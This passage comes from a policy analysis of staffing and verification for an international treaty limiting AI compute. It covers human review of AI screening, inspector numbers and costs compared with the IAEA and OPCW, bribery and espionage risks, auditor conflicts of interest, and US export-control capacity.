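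It is harder to imagine AI systems replacing people in grave decisions. If an American model concluded that China was hiding a data centre, the Chinese government would want to know what the president intended to do about it. Proof that the model was accurate wouldn't settle whether a commitment bound the American government, which is what China would need to know.

### Evidence that is not on a computer

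An AI system can read a chip inventory, but a robot or a person has to open the cabinet. In Plan A there are tens of millions of robots by 2032, so robots could do the physical inspections, though a data centre's owner might object to them more than to people. Harack thinks an inspector who walks through a data centre with only human senses is exceedingly unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because there is little to see except the layout, the hardware and its connections. A robot carries cameras, memory and possibly a hidden radio. The owner would have to inspect every chip inside it before letting it in, and rivals have struggled to do that with much simpler machines.

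A trustworthy inspector model would therefore not be enough, because the robot's hardware would also need to be trustworthy. The two sides could build the robots from simple parts, take apart a random sample of them, and keep each robot in the building permanently so that it never carried anything outside.

Human inspectors, by contrast, are easy to admit but can't keep up with millions of chips. Harack would use them to check a data centre's hardware at the start, re-check small parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and make random visits. Some witnesses will also speak only to a person whose promise of protection they believe, however trustworthy an AI monitor is.

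### Dividing the work

Most proposals have AI screen the records and people decide on whatever it flags. The weakness is that people never see what the AI clears. Harack suggests that human assessors could fill in while automated tests are still immature, make a final judgment that accounts for context, try to prove the software wrong, and take over cases it can't settle. He doubts that a person can add much to automated tests of something as large as a finished model. But a person can read a short plan of what an AI system is going to run and judge whether it makes sense.

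Monitors can reduce over-reliance on AI by having reviewers read the evidence and record a judgment before they open the AI's report. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Reviewing cases this way takes longer, so a treaty body might save it for those that could lead to an inspection or a penalty.

Planted cases help reviewers stay attentive. If a reviewer handles 100 alerts a day and five are fakes that a supervisor has made to look like violations, the reviewer will see 300 fakes in 60 working days. A reviewer who catches 270 of them has a detection rate of 90 percent, give or take about three points. The supervisor can reveal each fake afterwards, which gives the reviewer the feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers. The reviewer also no longer goes for years without seeing anything worth reporting.

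People can also check a random sample of the cases that the AI cleared, which works well for some violations and hardly at all for others. Take the site with 10,000 H100s, where a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP fills about a tenth of a month's records. If an auditor would recognise one of those records only one time in five, each random reading has a 2 percent chance of exposing the run:

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)^150 ≈ 0.95

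About 150 readings would be enough, even if somebody had sabotaged the AI monitor to ignore the run completely. But if the violation is a single conversation among a million, in which an AI system works out a forbidden algorithm, 150 readings have a 0.015 percent chance of including it, so the monitors would depend on the AI screening to find it.

### When a signature becomes a formality

A treaty may require a person to sign every decision, but the signature achieves nothing if the outcome would have been the same without it. The first obstacle to meaningful review is time. Someone who reads 240 pages a day can finish about five 50-page files. If they have to sign 200 such files a day, they can read less than 3 percent of the pages.

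A signer with enough time may still add little once the AI is good. Suppose the AI recommends clearing 10,000 cases and 1 percent of them are really violations. The signer refuses to clear half of the violations and, by mistake, 3 percent of the honest cases:

| Share of the AI's clearances that are wrong | Violations the signer stops | Honest cases the signer sends for investigation | Investigations per violation stopped |
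|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 297 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 300 | 600 |

Six needless investigations are worth it to stop a forbidden training run, and even 600 might be if the run could cause a catastrophe. But the signer's experience is very different in the second row, where nearly every refusal turns out to be a mistake and owners and colleagues complain each time. A sensible person in that position will stop refusing, and the signature will become a formality without anyone deciding that it should.

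The treaty body can measure how closely signers check the AI's recommendations by planting wrong ones among the real ones. If signers overturn wrong recommendations no more often than right ones, they are only adding delay. The treaty body could then give them fewer files, hide the AI's recommendation until they have reached a view, or drop the signature for minor cases. If it kept the signature requirement without giving signers time to read the files, they would take the blame for decisions the software had made.

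## How many monitors would be needed, and who would employ them?

Nobody has run an inspectorate for data centres, so the best guide to how many people one would need is the staffing of inspectorates under other treaties. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried a missile banned by a 1987 treaty, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

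The OPCW has about 100 inspectors worldwide, and its 2026 budget pays for 210 inspections of industrial sites (OPCW (2025)). The IAEA is larger, with about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about eleven days per site, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

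These numbers differ so much partly because of what a cheat could do between visits. At Votkinsk a single truck could have carried a banned missile, so inspectors had to watch the gate all the time. Nuclear material mostly stays where it is, so the IAEA can seal it, leave a camera running and come back later. AI chips also stay where they are, but a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run within days. Eleven days of visits a year might be enough to check that the chips are still there, but would not show what they had computed unless instruments recorded the work between visits.

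### From 90 inspectors to 40,000

*Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data centre industry, estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centres above 100 megawatts and another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 megawatts. That makes 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts, which is large enough for satellites to find them fairly reliably.

| Staffing | Inspectors for 335 sites | Inspectors for 1,325 sites | Cost per year |
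|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only, at the IAEA's ratio | 90 | 360 | €30–120 million |
| Two residents at every site | 670 | 2,650 | €220–880 million |
| Thirty above 100 MW, two elsewhere | 3,750 | 8,950 | €1.2–3 billion |
| Thirty at every site | 10,050 | 39,750 | €3.3–13 billion |

The costs assume about €330,000 for each inspector, which is the OPCW's verification budget of €33.2 million divided by 100.

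Two residents working 40 hours a week each can't keep watch around the clock, because they cover less than half of the week's 168 hours even if their shifts never overlap. With thirty people, about seven would be on duty at any moment, or fewer once some are on leave.

Thirty inspectors would be far too many for a small site. *Compute at Scale* estimates that running a large data centre costs at least single-digit millions of dollars per megawatt per year. At $2 million per megawatt, a ten-megawatt site costs $20 million a year to run, and thirty inspectors would add about $10 million, or half as much again. At a 1,000-megawatt site, they would add about half a percent. The third row of the table therefore looks like the most sensible plan for a treaty that starts before the instruments are ready.

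The count of sites is uncertain. It dates from 2023, before much of the recent building, but it also includes data centres of every kind, and probably only a small fraction of them held many AI chips. The number of chips gives a rough check. If the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data draw a kilowatt each, they need about 20,000 megawatts, enough for 2,000 sites of 10 megawatts or 200 of 100 megawatts. Big companies own most of the chips and prefer big sites, so the number of AI sites above 10 megawatts is probably in the hundreds. Newer chips draw more power than an H100, which would raise that number somewhat.

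None of these figures includes the analysts, technicians and managers who support the inspectors. An older fact sheet from the American Nuclear Society lists 918 staff and contractors in nuclear safeguards, so there may be more than one support worker for every inspector. The IAEA learned the value of analysts after it failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq around 1990. Avellar and Grunewald attribute that failure partly to inspections that concentrated on declared facilities. More inspectors at the same facilities would have been little help. The agency now also draws on a broad range of information about each country, but its conclusions are still cautious. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 countries that had given it the widest access. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

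A treaty would also need extra staff at the start to count the chips as owners move them into declared sites. If ten inspectors need a working week for each site, counting all the chips within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow would take about 200 people for 335 sites and nearly 800 for 1,325.

### When two people could do the work of thirty

The lower figures depend on instruments that record what happens when no monitor is there. With seals, cameras, network taps and a facility for re-running samples of the computing work, two resident monitors could inspect seals, follow up alarms and watch technicians replace faulty chips. They could keep up with the roughly one replacement a day expected at a site with 100,000 chips, but a site with a million chips would have about twelve a day.

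The IAEA also relies heavily on equipment. The same fact sheet lists 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities. Equivalent equipment for AI is much less advanced. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the systems Plan A needs do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect inspectors to have continuous access to the chips at first. Devices that enforce licences on the chips could reduce the inspectors' role later.

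Growth in computing power could cancel the savings. If it grew fourfold a year, as Plan A allows, and owners built more sites of the same size, keeping two resident inspectors at each site would take 10,600 people after one year and 42,400 after two, up from 2,650 at 1,325 sites. But the number of inspectors depends on how many sites there are, not how many chips. Twenty campuses of 1,000 megawatts could hold all of today's frontier chips, and thirty inspectors at each would total only 600 people. A treaty body short of staff should therefore press owners to build fewer, larger sites.

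A lower threshold would require more monitors. *Compute at Scale* estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of 0.1 megawatts or more, which would need 20,000 to 60,000 resident monitors at two per site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitors may have to cover quite small sites, because a cheat could link several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips for one large training run. Monitors could visit such sites at random but could hardly live at all of them.

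### Rival states or a treaty secretariat

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. This is partly because mutual inspection requires many more inspections as more countries join. If each of n countries inspects all the others, they have to arrange n × (n − 1) sets of inspections, which is 2 for two countries, 30 for six and nearly 36,000 for 190.

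The data show which inspectors governments chose, but not whether those inspectors caught more cheating than others would have. Still, Plan A and the draft by Scher and colleagues both begin with the United States and China, and if the two countries followed the pattern in the data, they would inspect each other. Each government would then get reports from inspectors it had chosen itself. Mutual inspection could also start sooner than inspection by an international agency. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

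The two governments would need officials as well as inspectors. In extracts from his interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which hundreds of officials on each side constantly called one another. He adds that the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time. An inspector employed by a rival government would also have an opportunity to spy, and Friedman doubts that either side could trust the other not to use it.

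A secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated than those of inspectors sent by the parties. In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' inspectors. For a multilateral AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new body modelled on the OPCW rather than giving the job to the IAEA.

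Money is a persistent weakness of such bodies. The OPCW's members kept its latest budget to zero nominal growth, and 32 of them were behind with their payments in November 2025. At 3 percent inflation, a budget frozen for ten years would lose about a quarter of its buying power. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic, and in *Agenda Item 13* (2025) the Indian delegation urged it to ensure a return to that number in 2027. According to the IAEA's budget document for 2025, members paid so late in 2023 that the agency had unprecedented cash problems. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload, strained budgets and increasing dependence on voluntary contributions for new capabilities.

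A compute inspectorate would outgrow a fixed budget within a year or two, but a levy on each data centre would raise more money as the work grew. Plan A's verification hardware would add an estimated 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, and a levy of similar size could pay for staff.

A secretariat can't force a state to admit its inspectors either. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). A rival state that lost access could at least respond with its own sanctions.

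Governments could combine these employers. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would continue to inspect and gather intelligence themselves alongside the treaty's technical body. Because Plan A relies on national regulators, it could need many fewer foreign inspectors. Suppose a national regulator makes 300 inspections a year and a team from a rival country repeats 30 of them at random. If the regulator had falsified a tenth of its reports, the team would have a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one inspection with a false report, though it would still have to recognise that the report was false.

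### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Employing a hundred such engineers at $1 million each would cost about as much as running the whole OPCW. They are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, so an inspectorate would have to hire one in ten of them to get 500.

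Most monitors don't need those skills. A data centre technician can check seals and count servers, and the treaty body could keep its few highly paid experts for judging research and disputed results. In Plan A's later years, companies would have little reason to outbid the treaty body for human engineers, but fewer people would have learned the work in industry.

The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. A body of 2,650 inspectors with the same rule would have to replace about 380 a year. Moving inspectors between sites seems a better way to stop them growing too close to a data centre's owner, because the organisation keeps their expertise.

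Rotation also helps against bribery. A bribe of $1 million is about ten years' pay for an inspector and a trivial expense for a company hiding a large training run. If one inspector in twenty would accept it and the treaty body pairs inspectors at random, the chance that both would accept is one in 400, and an owner who approaches an honest one risks exposure. Resident inspectors who share a small town with the owner's staff for years are easier to corrupt, so the pairs would have to change often.

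Espionage is a stronger reason to keep the number of inspectors down. If one inspector in a thousand were a spy, 40,000 inspectors would include about 40 spies and 2,650 would include two or three. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting visits to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Such visits would expose few trade secrets, but they would be useless for judging research.

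Poor working conditions make all these problems worse. In *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026), the chief of cabinet to the IAEA's director-general complained that people now expect inspectors to fly ten hours in economy class and then inspect a nuclear facility.

### When companies pay their own auditors

Private auditors could hire faster than a government can. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS, the US export-control bureau, accredit outside firms to inspect chips, though no such system exists yet. But an auditor that reports a customer's violation may lose that customer. Carbon verifiers in the EU face this problem, and so will Accenture if Anthropic pays it directly.

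The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

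A compute regulator could copy all of this, with companies paying into the pool. The approach should work well for chip counts and job records, but the result may not carry over completely. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a smoke measurement, whereas two experts may disagree about whether an experiment was forbidden. Random assignment would also make little difference with only two or three firms able to audit a leading AI company.

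Financial regulation has a related precedent. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created a board to inspect the work of audit firms and funded it through fees on listed companies. The Act also required the partner leading a company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years.

### The export-control bureau

BIS is the closest existing thing to a compute inspectorate, and it is small. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the bureau's funded posts rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that it had no long-term workforce plan. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

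In the 2025 financial year BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, and officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Twelve officers would each have done about 135 checks, or two to three a week. That leaves less than two working days for each check, including travel and paperwork, while the IAEA spends four to five inspector-days in the field on each verification activity. BIS officers also check every other kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so few can specialise in AI servers. They have little time on each check to discover that a warehouse is full of replicas, as prosecutors allege one was in the Super Micro case.

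The bureau's 2026 budget is $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 posts. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request would add 290 special agents and 38 specialised engineers, and raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. At Votkinsk's staffing level, 65 officers could staff only two data centres.

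Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that export enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines. That is a good argument for hiring them, but it would not apply to a treaty body, whose most important offenders would be governments that pay no fines. Justifying agents by the fines they bring in could also draw them towards companies that are easy to fine.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, testified in July that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Avellar and Grunewald think the extra money would not fully close the gap, so they favour checks that companies and private auditors can carry out. On 16 November the bureau issued a rule that extends export controls to some foreign data centres whose customers use the chips remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim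 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This adds to the bureau's work, because officials will have to find out who is using the chips at those sites as well as where the chips are.
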